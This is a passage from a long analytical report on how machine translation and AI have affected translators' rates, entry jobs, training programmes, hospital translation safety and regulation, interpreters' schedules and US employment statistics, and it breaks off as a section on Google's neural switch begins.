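Personal accounts show how rate cuts happen, though not how common they are. One British translator told the Chartered Institute that an agency had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier and now wanted to cut them again. In 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), a Chinese feature about four translators and interpreters, Pan Ting describes agencies lowering their rates several times from 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters each time, and ending payment for repeated text. Pan says that correcting a machine draft pays less but can take as much work as translating from scratch, and that clients can use AI to argue for a lower price even when it doesn't work well.

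Anna, the founder of a small translation company, told the same publication that rates for well-paid written work had fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. She blames AI, but also the number of English graduates entering the market and foreign companies cutting back in China. Her company's income had already halved in the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be responsible for the whole decline.

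### Fewer ways into the profession

Simple jobs used to pay beginners while they learned. Tianyi, an interpreter in the Chinese feature, remembers small forums, campus lectures and factory visits where clients accepted a novice. According to the feature, AI subtitles now cover many small and medium-sized events, and clients holding important events prefer interpreters with five or ten years of experience, which beginners can't get without being hired. A British respondent also described a shortage of entry-level jobs and internships. These are only a few people's accounts, but the explanation is plausible because clients would now often trust a machine with the texts they would give a novice.

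Experienced translators may also be less willing to teach. Of the 48 respondents in the Quebec survey who could supervise students, 27 per cent said AI had made them unwilling to do so and another 21 per cent less willing, while 15 per cent were more willing. Nearly half of all respondents had worked for over 20 years. If beginners can't enter the profession, agencies could eventually run short of people able to revise difficult texts.

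Two well-known schools are closing their programmes. One of them, the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, announced in 2025 that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. 樊 reports that many people blamed AI, but quotes nobody at the institute saying so. The institute also teaches subjects such as arms control, so machine translation probably isn't the whole explanation.

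The evidence is more direct for Bar-Ilan University in Israel, whose Senate voted on 12 May 2026 to close its translation department, founded in 1972. NEWSru.co.il's *В Израиле больше нельзя будет получить степень по переводу на русский язык* (2026) reports that the university told students it would admit no new students from the next academic year. According to Israel Hayom's *AI won* (2026), enrolment had been falling and the staff had tried to reverse this with a new curriculum, but "the accelerated effects of artificial intelligence" overtook their efforts. The newspaper doesn't name who gave this explanation. No other Israeli institution offers a translation degree. Research students can finish in other departments, and the university may start a new research track.

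Falling enrolment measures what young people expect from the profession, which may be better or worse than what translators experience. A student who reads that AI has replaced translators may choose another subject whether or not it's true.

### Specialists whose work has held up

Anna's company now focuses on medicine, where drug approvals and overseas inspections still bring in steady orders. Its annual income has been 600,000 to 700,000 yuan since 2023, close to the 700,000 to 800,000 it made before the pandemic. She uses AI to prepare for conferences and to draft simple texts. Another translator in the feature, Xia Tian, has a full-time job at a drug company and earns 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year on the side, accepting only work that pays at least 250 yuan per thousand characters.

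Some British translators also report full calendars, mostly thanks to regular clients and recommendations. One turned work away in January 2026 after a year of decline, and wondered whether clients were discovering the drawbacks of AI. Several described interpreting as steadier than written translation.

These people found work that clients are reluctant to leave to a machine, and they often deal with those clients directly. Consistent with this, the Belgian survey found that satisfaction with income was twice as high for direct translation clients as for agencies. But specialising doesn't guarantee an income. Translators with good reputations may find it easier to specialise and to attract direct clients, and a beginner doesn't have Anna's ten years of contacts. There may also be too little medical work for everyone who has lost general work to move into it.

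## Hospitals: translated instructions, interpreters and required human review

Some translators have kept medical work because a mistake can injure someone. Researchers have mostly studied discharge instructions, the page or two of advice on medicines, wound care and warning signs that a patient takes home. About 28.5 million people in the United States have limited English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), and about half of the adults among them report having faced a language barrier in health care.

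*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8 per cent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. A professional translation commonly takes several days, and by then the patient has gone home.

### Tests on discharge instructions

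Doctors were already using Google Translate to translate patient instructions before ChatGPT existed. For *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to judge Google Translate's versions of 20 common phrases. Accuracy ranged from 94 per cent in Spanish to 55 per cent in Armenian.

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 real discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections. Professional translators graded a human and a machine translation of each section without knowing which was which. An error counted as clinically important if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

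| Language | Sections with an important error: software | Sections: professional | Instructions with at least one: software | Instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

One harmful mistranslation turned a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into a "test tube". In another translation, a warning to expect changes in sensation after surgery became a warning to expect "changes in poetry".

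The software was a specialised neural system from Microsoft, so the table is poor evidence about language models. The hospital chose this system over a language model because of a trial on two instructions per language and its staff's worry that a language model would make things up. The professionals also did surprisingly badly, with an important error in 59 per cent of the Chinese instructions. Either the graders were very strict or the hospital's usual translations are less safe than people assume.

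In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025), Brewster, Tse and colleagues tested the language model ChatGPT-4o on 20 texts from a children's hospital. They had 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers grade translations into six languages. For overall quality in Armenian, ChatGPT scored 2.4 out of 5 and professional translators scored 3.6. In Bengali, ChatGPT scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5, and in Spanish the two were also about level. When a professional corrected ChatGPT's draft, the result matched or beat the ordinary professional translation in all six languages.

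A conference abstract, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), is more favourable to machine translation. Medical interpreters graded Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese translations of 53 instructions, which still contained the doctors' spelling mistakes, and often mistook machine translations for human ones. ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate did not make significantly more clinically significant errors than professionals, and both were "non-inferior" in preserving the meaning.

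"Non-inferior" means that any shortfall is smaller than a limit the researchers chose in advance. The limit here was 0.5 points on a five-point scale, while Martos and colleagues allowed only 0.2. But the looser limit doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about Chinese, because the Seattle software scored more than 0.9 points below the professionals on meaning. Differences in the software and the graders are more likely reasons.

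Two other studies had good results in Spanish. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in 2025 that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90 per cent of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. Accuracy was lower in Russian, at about 89 per cent for ChatGPT and 80 per cent for Google, according to the review *Beyond translation*. Up to 6 per cent of the sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error. For *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), Carreras Tartak had physicians and interpreters check 100 instructions that Claude Sonnet had translated. They flagged one over regional vocabulary, but the study had no human translations for comparison.

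Medical research moves more slowly than AI development. Brewster and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from November 2024, and Wu and colleagues tested tools from September 2024. Current models probably do better in Armenian and Somali, but a hospital can't tell how much better from a general ranking like WMT's, which included no patient leaflets.

### Why a good average can hide a dangerous leaflet

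If 1 per cent of a system's sentences contain a dangerous error, and the errors are independent, a 30-sentence leaflet has a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) of containing none. About 26 per cent of such leaflets would therefore contain at least one. If graders give each dangerous sentence 1 point out of 5 and every other sentence 5, the average score is still 4.96, so the problem is hard to see in the average.

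| Sentences with a dangerous error | Average score out of 5 | Leaflets with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.80 | 79% |
| 1% | 4.96 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 4.996 | 3% |

A clumsy system that scores 4.5 on every sentence but never makes a dangerous error would rank below all three, although it would be the safest for patients. For 99 per cent of leaflets to be free of dangerous errors, a system could make only about one such error in every 3,000 sentences.

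Errors aren't always independent. If a system gets a drug's name wrong, it may repeat the mistake throughout the leaflet, so several errors reach the same patient. In the Seattle study, the software and the professionals each made important errors in ten Spanish sections, but the software's errors affected eight sets of instructions and the professionals' only four. That difference could be due to chance, but a hospital that counted only faulty sections would miss it.

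Small tests are also bad at ruling out rare errors. Wu and colleagues had hospital translators check four instructions in three languages. The average scores were close, at 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Microsoft Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate, but only ChatGPT made no potentially harmful errors in its 12 translations. A tool that makes a harmful error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of making none in 12. Even in a test of 100 documents, there is a 13 per cent chance of missing a problem that affects 2 per cent of documents.

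### The American review requirement

US regulations deal with this risk by requiring a person to check the translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers national origin, which includes limited English, as the National Health Law Program (2025) explains. Under eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of three conditions applies:

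- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the patient
- "accuracy is essential"
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language"

Instructions for a child with a feeding tube would meet all three conditions, while a reminder of the clinic's opening hours might meet none. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) declined a request to require review of every machine translation, according to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*.

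HHS proposed the requirement in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Its reason, quoted in Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, was that studies had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That reason is now much weaker for Spanish than for Somali, but the rule treats all languages alike.

The requirement is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest still applies.

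How strictly HHS enforces the review requirement is less clear. In September HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its communication with a deaf patient, so the department does still act on communication failures. But that case concerned disability, and it doesn't show that anyone checks whether hospitals review their machine translations.

HHS has also narrowed what counts as discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law. Under a new rule, described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the department no longer relies on disparate impact, the harm that a seemingly neutral policy does to one group. The change may make some complaints about language services harder to win, but it doesn't remove the review requirement from the Section 1557 regulation.

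Because the regulation puts the duty on the hospital, whichever software it buys, the hospital has a reason to keep paying translators even when the software's drafts are usually right. The regulation also means that the reviewer shares the blame for a bad translation. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) warns that faster work can hide errors and shift responsibility between clinicians, translators and interpreters.

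### What the review costs

In the study by Brewster and colleagues, correcting ChatGPT's draft took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. But those texts averaged only 75 words, while the median instruction in Seattle had 243. At the same speeds, that would take about 23 minutes to correct and 55 to translate. The hospital also has to find a translator for the right language while the patient waits.

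The time saved varied greatly by language. Correcting the poor Armenian drafts took 11.2 minutes, compared with 13.0 for a new translation. The Somali drafts were also poor, but correcting them took only 3.9 minutes, compared with 21.0 for a new translation. Linguists then rated the corrected Somali texts below the professional translations for accuracy and fluency, whereas graders scored the corrected Armenian texts above the professional translations for overall quality. Whoever edited the Somali drafts may have trusted them too much, and the regulation can't guarantee that the review it requires will be careful.

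Faster work may not reduce translators' total hours in hospitals, because so many patients who need a translation now get none. Suppose a hospital pays for translations from scratch for 8 per cent of the patients who need one, then switches to having translators correct machine drafts. Translators' total hours rise once the hospital serves more than 8 × 16.8/7.1, or about 19 per cent, of those patients. If hospitals could skip the review, much of that extra work would not go to translators.

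Requiring review can also harm patients if the hospital can't afford it and gives them a page in English instead. If 1,000 Russian-speaking patients all got unreviewed machine translations, up to 60 would get one with a potentially harmful error, based on the study by Kong and colleagues. If the hospital translated for only 8 per cent of them, 920 would get a page they may not be able to read, and some would probably put it through a free app at home. These studies didn't track patients after they went home, so they don't show which policy does more harm.

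Whether to wait for a professional translation probably depends on the language. The Seattle graders found no clear difference in important errors in Spanish, so waiting days for a professional seems to add little safety. In Somali, the software's instructions were so bad that an English page and a conversation with an interpreter would be safer. Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center, recommends going through the instructions with the patient and a phone or video interpreter, or sending them to professional translators. The conversation lets patients ask questions but leaves them with nothing to reread at home in their own language.

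Brewster and colleagues would allow unreviewed translation for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, and only in languages where the system has passed strict tests.

### Interpreting by machine

A different part of the regulation covers speech. HHS describes machine translation as text-based, according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*. When a patient needs an interpreter, the hospital must offer a qualified one, although the patient may decline. In an emergency, staff can rely on another adult until a qualified interpreter is available. An app can therefore help, but the hospital can't offer it instead of the interpreter.

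An automatic interpreter usually consists of three programs run in sequence. The first turns speech into text, the second translates the text, and the third reads the translation aloud. An early mistake carries through to the later steps. If the first program transcribes the doctor's "fifteen" as "fifty", the patient will hear the wrong dose even if the second translates the text perfectly.

Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, tested a system of this kind that their university had developed. English- and Spanish-speaking pairs acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations, and nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and of certified interpreters. The app scored 4.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning, and the interpreters scored 4.82. The gap was much larger for fluency, at 3.72 against 4.86, mainly because of the app's flat voice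 and misplaced pauses. The clinicians also had less confidence in using the app for care.

Scripts leave out the interruptions and half-finished sentences of a real appointment. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) kept some of these in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* by using 14 passages of doctors' real speech, with every "um" and "ah". A researcher read the passages into Google Translate's voice mode, which translated them into six languages, and trained interpreters translated the original recordings into the same languages. Other translators put the results back into English, and a clinician checked them for medically important errors, such as "sciatica" coming back as "cyst". The clinician found errors in 33.3 per cent of the app's translations and 4.8 per cent of the interpreters'. The app's error rate was 14.3 per cent for Spanish and Vietnamese and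 42.9 per cent for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

Translating back into English can add errors, but this should affect both groups. The interpreters had taken a four-week course and none held national certification, so the app wasn't compared with the most qualified interpreters available. However, they worked from recordings, which is easier than interpreting in a busy clinic.

Neither study tested the parts of an interpreter's job that depend on live conversation. An interpreter has to decide when to stop a doctor who has talked for too long. If a patient says yes but looks confused, the interpreter can tell the doctor, who can explain again. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* lists clarifying medical information and mediating cultural differences among the things interpreters do besides translating accurately.

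A translator can correct a leaflet before the patient sees it, but the patient hears an error in a spoken translation immediately. Singh and colleagues suggest keeping an interpreter involved when the stakes are high. This would save little labour, because an interpreter who has to listen to every sentence could translate it themselves.

Monash Health, an Australian hospital network, is testing real-time AI translation in ten languages. Of its patients, 45 per cent speak a language other than English at home (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*).

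### LanguageLine's interpreters

Many hospitals buy interpreting by phone. AI has so far affected interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions, a California company that supplies this service, mostly by changing their schedules. Thompson (2026) interviewed half a dozen employees for *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, an article published in September. They said conditions had worsened after the company introduced NiCE, an AI program for managing staff, in 2025.

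Sara Ramirez, a part-time Spanish interpreter, used to have a few minutes between calls and now gets as little as 15 seconds in busy hours. Her break times change, and whole shifts are cancelled at short notice. Karolina Yermak, who interprets Russian, said the pace leaves her so exhausted that she makes mistakes late in the day. If she is typical, patients on the phone may get worse interpreting than one would expect from Feinberg's figure of 4.8 per cent.

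The Communications Workers of America surveyed 161 LanguageLine workers, and a majority reported high levels of burnout and too little time between calls. The union is trying to organise these workers, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond.

Some interpreters have also lost income. NPR's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) reports that one interpreter's earnings from LanguageLine fell by 18 per cent from 2024 to 2025, and a part-time interpreter's fell by over 70 per cent. The company's code of conduct barred them from working for other translation services to make up the difference.

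LanguageLine told NPR in May that it had adjusted schedules because of "lower-than-expected volumes", which it blamed on industry-wide problems, including the current administration's policies. The company said it was piloting AI for "routine, repetitive tasks" that its interpreters rarely handle. It called this "market expansion" and said it wasn't aiming to cut jobs.

Tighter scheduling can make interpreters busier even when there are fewer calls. Suppose each call lasts ten minutes. An interpreter takes 4.6 calls an hour with three minutes between them, and 5.9 with 15 seconds. The company then needs about 21 per cent fewer interpreters for the same number of calls, even though no machine has interpreted any of them. In employment figures, that loss of hours would look the same as one caused by automatic interpreting.

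## Google Translate and translators' jobs in the United States

Google Translate started as a website in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. People took it up faster in some American cities than in others, and *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) used those differences to estimate its effect on translators' employment. If the app does some of translators' work, the number of translators should have grown more slowly in cities where people used it more. The national total alone can't show this effect, because immigration, trade and recessions also change it.

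Frey and Llanos-Paredes compare 695 local labour markets, with estimates running to 2023. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT, and for the first six years Google still used its weaker phrase-based system. The results therefore concern free software of modest quality and apply only indirectly to language models.

### Separating cause from coincidence

The researchers measured use by how much people in each area searched for Google Translate. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the research, lists the other data as job adverts, wages and the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Search interest is a rough measure of use, because people with the app on their phone have no reason to search for it and Chrome can translate a web page without a search. If these errors are random, they blur the differences between areas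 and make the estimated effect too small.

A simple comparison of cities could also reverse cause and effect, because people may rely on the app more where translators are scarce. Immigration could affect both app use and translator employment. Immigrants use translation software, and they create work for interpreters in courts and hospitals, which would hide some of the app's effect.

Economists deal with this by looking for an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs. Suppose a phone company had installed the app on every phone it sold, and had a larger market share in some cities for reasons unrelated to languages or the local economy. If use was 2 points higher in those cities and translators' employment growth was 1.4 points lower, the estimated effect would be −1.4/2, or −0.7 points of growth per point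 of use. The calculation leaves out all other differences in use, including any that come from a shortage of translators.

An instrument must change use by a measurable amount, which researchers can confirm with data. It must also affect translators only through that change, which researchers have to argue for because no test fully proves it. If the phone company in the example had mostly served declining cities, researchers would mistake the effects of that decline for effects of the app.

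Frey and Llanos-Paredes report that their instrumental estimates support the negative relationship between use of Google Translate and translators' employment. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat an analysis where there should be no effect. If use of the app also seemed to reduce the number of plumbers, for instance, something other than translation would have to be responsible.

### Jobs that never existed

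According to Coconote's notes, each one-point increase in Google Translate use lowered the growth of translators' employment by about 0.7 percentage points. If the number of translators in a city would otherwise have grown by 10 per cent, one more point of use would reduce that growth to about 9.3 per cent. Use is measured by search interest, so a point doesn't correspond to one per cent of the population.

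Frey estimates that the United States added about 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than it would have without widespread machine translation. This is not a count of dismissals. If a city went from 100 translators to 120 over that period, but would have reached 130 without machine translation, it is ten jobs short even if nobody lost one. The estimate is therefore compatible with Understanding AI's calculation that the number of US translators and interpreters rose by 19 per cent between 2010 and 2021.

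The effect would still be very large for such a small occupation. Slator reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 jobs in 2023. With another 28,000 there would have been 106,300, so the actual number was about 26 per cent lower. Much of the loss presumably fell on people who would otherwise have become translators. They don't appear in surveys of the profession, and many probably never knew that Google Translate had affected their choice of career.

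The total of 28,000 is less certain than the finding that the effect was negative. Comparing cities shows how much worse translators did where use was high than where it was low, but not how they would have done if the software had never existed. If businesses all over the country started using machine translation for their websites, translators everywhere would lose work, and the comparison would miss that loss. Moves between cities make the loss look larger than it is. If a job moves from Miami to Denver, the gap between the two cities grows by two jobs, although the country hasn't lost any.

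### The translation industry's objection

In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports the objections of Gabriel Fairman, the founder of the translation software company wxrks. Fairman argues that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while most paid translation is for large companies, which buy it from vendors on long-term contracts. Translation agencies already have networks of freelancers, so they don't advertise each job. On this view, searches and job adverts reveal little about the market for translators.

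The objection about job adverts mostly does not apply, because Frey and Llanos-Paredes used employment data for their main result. They used adverts for a separate question, whether employers in other fields still ask for foreign languages.

The point about searches is much better. A manufacturer in Ohio can send its manuals to a freelancer in New Mexico. Searches in Ohio are a poor measure of what the manufacturer buys, and those in New Mexico don't measure it at all. An instrumental variable doesn't solve this problem, because it can't turn local searches into a measure of corporate demand from the rest of the country.

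But searches do predict translators' employment, which would be unexpected if they were irrelevant to translators' work, and the placebo regressions make a general local decline a less likely explanation. The searches probably reflect demand from households, small businesses and local organisations, some of which would once have hired a translator or interpreter. The study therefore provides rather little evidence about the large contracts Fairman has in mind.

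Fairman also suggests that the 28,000 jobs may exist in other countries, because it is now easier to hire translators worldwide. This could well be true, but American translators would still have lost the work. It would explain the pattern across cities only if the places where people searched most for Google Translate also sent the most translation abroad. Machine translation could also have helped move the work, since an agency that pays for post-editing by the word can look for editors wherever rates are lowest.

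### Wages and foreign languages in other jobs

Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that in the Oxford study, translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and later recovered, as translators moved to complex work that the software couldn't do.

Average wages can recover without anyone getting a raise, though. If three translators earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and the lowest-paid one leaves the profession, the average rises from $50,000 to $55,000. Some of the recovery could have happened this way, if translators of simple texts left and specialists stayed.

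The study's other main result concerns jobs outside translation, in fields such as sales, health care, customer service and education, where employers have long asked for languages. Using millions of job adverts, Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that demand for skills in Spanish, Chinese, French, German and Japanese grew more slowly in areas where people used machine translation more. The effect was smaller in IT and engineering, which Frey takes as a sign that technical jobs still need people who can handle complex conversations.

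This effect could matter to more people than the one on translators, because far more workers use a second language in other jobs. OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) describes a general choice between having the language skills oneself and relying on "digital and human mediators". A salesperson who emails a customer in Osaka once a month can now manage with software, and the employer may stop asking for Japanese. But a job advert only lists what the employer asks for. A hotel in Miami that gets plenty of Spanish-speaking applicants may not bother to list Spanish, even if staff speak it all day.

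### Official figures up to 2025

The most detailed official series comes from an annual survey of employers. The 2004 figures below are from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*, and the others are from WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary*, a web page that compiles the Bureau's data. Pay figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| May of | Interpreters and translators employed | Median pay |
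|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,410 | $33,860 |
| 2015 | 49,650 | $44,190 |
| 2019 | 58,870 | $51,830 |
| 2020 | 56,920 | $52,330 |
| 2021 | 52,170 | $49,110 |
| 2023 | 51,560 | $57,090 |
| 2025 | 52,060 | $60,170 |

The Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) reports that the number of translators and interpreters in the US was growing rapidly until around 2010, when growth slowed sharply as Google Translate became popular. In the last five years the number has fallen, and their share of all US employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak. The newsletter links this decline to newer AI translation.

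The dates in the table don't fit that explanation very well. The number of employees fell by 11 per cent between May 2019 and May 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and has barely changed since 2021. The pandemic is an obvious alternative, because it closed schools, emptied courtrooms and cancelled conferences, although neural machine translation was also in wide use by then. Translators' share of employment has kept falling since 2021 mainly because the rest of the economy added jobs.

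The earlier turning point isn't entirely clear either. Employment grew by 19 per cent between 2015 and 2019, when Google's translations improved most, although a change in the official classification makes the comparison slightly uncertain. Frey and Llanos-Paredes could reply that employment would have grown even faster without Google Translate, and the national series can't show whether they are right.

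The survey is also slow to reflect change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of responses, the oldest from November 2022. An agency that answered in 2022 and has since let half its translators go may still count as a typical employer. For 2021, the Bureau gives a relative standard error of 2.9 per cent, which means a sampling margin of about 3,000 jobs either way. The small changes in employment since then are well within that margin.

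Translators' median pay rose by 16.1 per cent from 2019 to 2025, while pay in the typical occupation rose by 24.5 per cent. If translators' pay had kept up, their median would be about $64,500 instead of $60,170.

Translators' median pay is 18 per cent above the median for all US workers, but their mean pay, $66,360, is below the national mean of $69,770. A minority of very high earners, such as surgeons and chief executives, pulls up the national mean. The Financial Times is therefore right that translators' pay has dropped below the whole-economy average, and the Bureau is also right that a typical translator earns more than a typical worker.

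### A forecast that keeps starting lower

The Bureau also publishes ten-year projections, which use a broader count that includes the self-employed. It expected very fast growth in the projections based on 2016, which Slator reported. The later rows come from Slator, WageDex and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Starting year | Jobs | Projected growth over ten years | Expected openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
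| 2016 | 68,200 | 18% | – |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 2% | 7,500 |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 1.7% | 6,900 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 2% | 6,000 |

The 2016 projection implied 80,300 jobs by 2026, which is 6,400 more than there were in 2025. The last three projections all show slight growth, but each starts from a lower number of jobs than the one before. Almost all the expected openings come from people retiring or changing occupation, and the number expected each year has dropped by a fifth over two editions. For someone considering the profession, that drop probably matters more than the projected growth of 2 per cent.

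The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and makes only cautious adjustments for AI. The Bureau warns that this method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster than in the past. Its projection for translators would be a reasonable baseline if machine translation improved as slowly as older office software did, but there isn't much reason to expect that.

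The Bureau also expects more work for American Sign Language interpreters as deaf people use more video relay services, in which an interpreter on a video call relays the conversation. Because the projection combines interpreters and translators, that growth could hide a decline in written translation.

### Freelancers, hours and work abroad

The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, and the recent decline seems to be concentrated among them. The broader count, which includes them, fell by 4,400 jobs between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, the number of self-employed jobs also fell by about 4,400, from about 25,100 (32 per cent of the total) to about 20,700 (28 per cent), so the number of employees hardly changed. Because the published shares are rounded, the true fall in self-employment could be anywhere from 3,600 to 5,100. Two years of data on a small occupation can mislead,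 but the pattern is plausible because an agency can stop sending work to a freelancer without dismissing anyone. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on online marketplaces fell much more steeply, by almost 50 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

The Bureau's pay data also exclude American freelancers' rates, so they would not show a cut like the one Petr Čermoch described to the Financial Times. Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video but cut the rate to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn as much per hour as before.

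Lost hours are nearly as hard to see. For most jobs, the employer survey calculates annual wages by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full working year. An interpreter on $28.93 an hour is therefore recorded as earning about $60,170 a year, even if the employer has cut their week from 40 hours to 20. The LanguageLine interpreters who lost income through worse schedules would still have the same recorded wage, and would still be included in the headcount as long as they stayed on the payroll.

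The figures also don't show where the work goes. The US figures look the same whether an agency in Chicago replaces an American freelancer with software or with a freelancer in Brazil, even though the second doesn't reduce the amount of human translation worldwide.

The Financial Times also argues that AI has made the job itself worse. Programmers can leave much of the routine typing to AI agents and spend more time on design, but for translators the machine took over the creative part, finding the right words in another language, and left them to check the result. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, said that checking a machine's draft thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating. Several experienced translators refuse such work, and less skilled people are taking their place. These accounts come from interviews for a book on technology and work,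 so they don't show how common the experience is. The translators in Merali's study were free to use a model as they liked, and they got faster with it. Employment statistics don't separate translators who work that way from those who are given a machine's draft to check at a lower rate.

### How translated text can grow without more translators

Much of the growth in translated text involves material that nobody would have paid a translator for. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, found that introducing machine translation on eBay raised exports on the site by 17.5 per cent. A seller of second-hand camera lenses would never have hired someone to translate each listing. The software produced a lot of new translation and trade while taking very little work from translators.

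As the elasticity example showed, translators' hours don't have to rise even when the extra text would once have gone to a professional. Suppose a company used to order a million words a year, all translated from scratch at 400 words an hour, which took 2,500 hours. It now translates three million words a year, publishing 40 per cent of them unedited and having people correct the other 1.8 million at 720 words an hour, which also takes 2,500 hours. If it translated only two million words, with the same share unedited, the hours would fall by a third.

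Revenue can also grow without more translators. Frey writes that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. The country has roughly 70,000 to 80,000 translators and interpreters, so the 2021 figure comes to about half a million dollars for each of them. Most of the money must therefore go to other things, such as software, project managers and translators abroad, and the figure may well cover more than the United States. This makes it a poor measure of how much work American translators get.

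### Other countries

International evidence is more reassuring, but most of it is older. The OECD's *Not lost in translation* covers vacancies in ten countries, but only up to 2019. Lightcast, the company that supplied the data, summarised the findings in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023). It reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of vacancies, but that employers increasingly wanted AI skills. Lightcast's economist Layla O'Kane concluded that translators were using AI to get more done.

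This doesn't contradict Frey and Llanos-Paredes, because vacancies can hold steady and still be lower than they would have been without the software. Employers also advertise to replace staff who leave. Employment of American translators also rose by 19 per cent from 2015 to 2019. The vacancy data end three years before ChatGPT's release and miss most freelance work, so they were already a poor basis for reassurance when Lightcast published its summary in 2023.

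According to the industry report that Peng Tianyang quoted in 2026, the number of people working in translation in China was growing by 0.9 per cent a year, whereas the broader US count fell by almost 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. But the Chinese total of 6.9 million is more than 90 times the American one, in a country with about four times the population. The Chinese report must use a much wider definition, perhaps including people who translate as part of another job. Those people could lose most of their translation work and still be counted.

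## Freelance platforms: translators, writers and programmers after new AI releases

Official statistics show little about freelancers, but freelance platforms record almost all activity on their sites, including job posts, proposals, contracts, prices and ratings. Most contracts are short, so a client can stop hiring within weeks of a new AI release. A manufacturer with a long agency contract would take longer to react.

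The same features make platforms unrepresentative. Clients use them for jobs they can separate from the rest of the business and give to a stranger, often for low pay, and such jobs are also easy to give to a model. Many freelancers use the platform only as a sideline. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, followed freelancers on one large platform before and after ChatGPT's release. The translators in their data took on a translation job in only 19 per cent of months and averaged $112 a month from such jobs. Even a steep fall in platform earnings may therefore reduce a translator's total income only slightly.

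### Comparing two markets

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose clients post 1,000 translation jobs a month before a release and 800 after it, while posts for construction drawings, which the new software can't produce, fall from 500 to 450. If translation jobs had followed the same trend, they would also have fallen by 10 per cent, to 900. The estimated effect of the release is the remaining fall from 900 to 800, or about 11 per cent.

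This comparison works only if the two markets would have moved together without the release. If demand for construction drawings fell because of a building slump, translation might have stayed at 1,000 without the release, in which case the true effect would be 20 per cent. Researchers usually check that the markets moved together before the release, but that check can't detect a slump that began afterwards.

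### Google's switch to neural translation

Google replaced its phrase-based translation system with a neural one in 2016 and 2017. *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* uses transactions on a major platform to measure what then happened to regular translation and to transcreation. Transcreation means adapting a text creatively to another culture, as when an advertising slogan may need a new joke.

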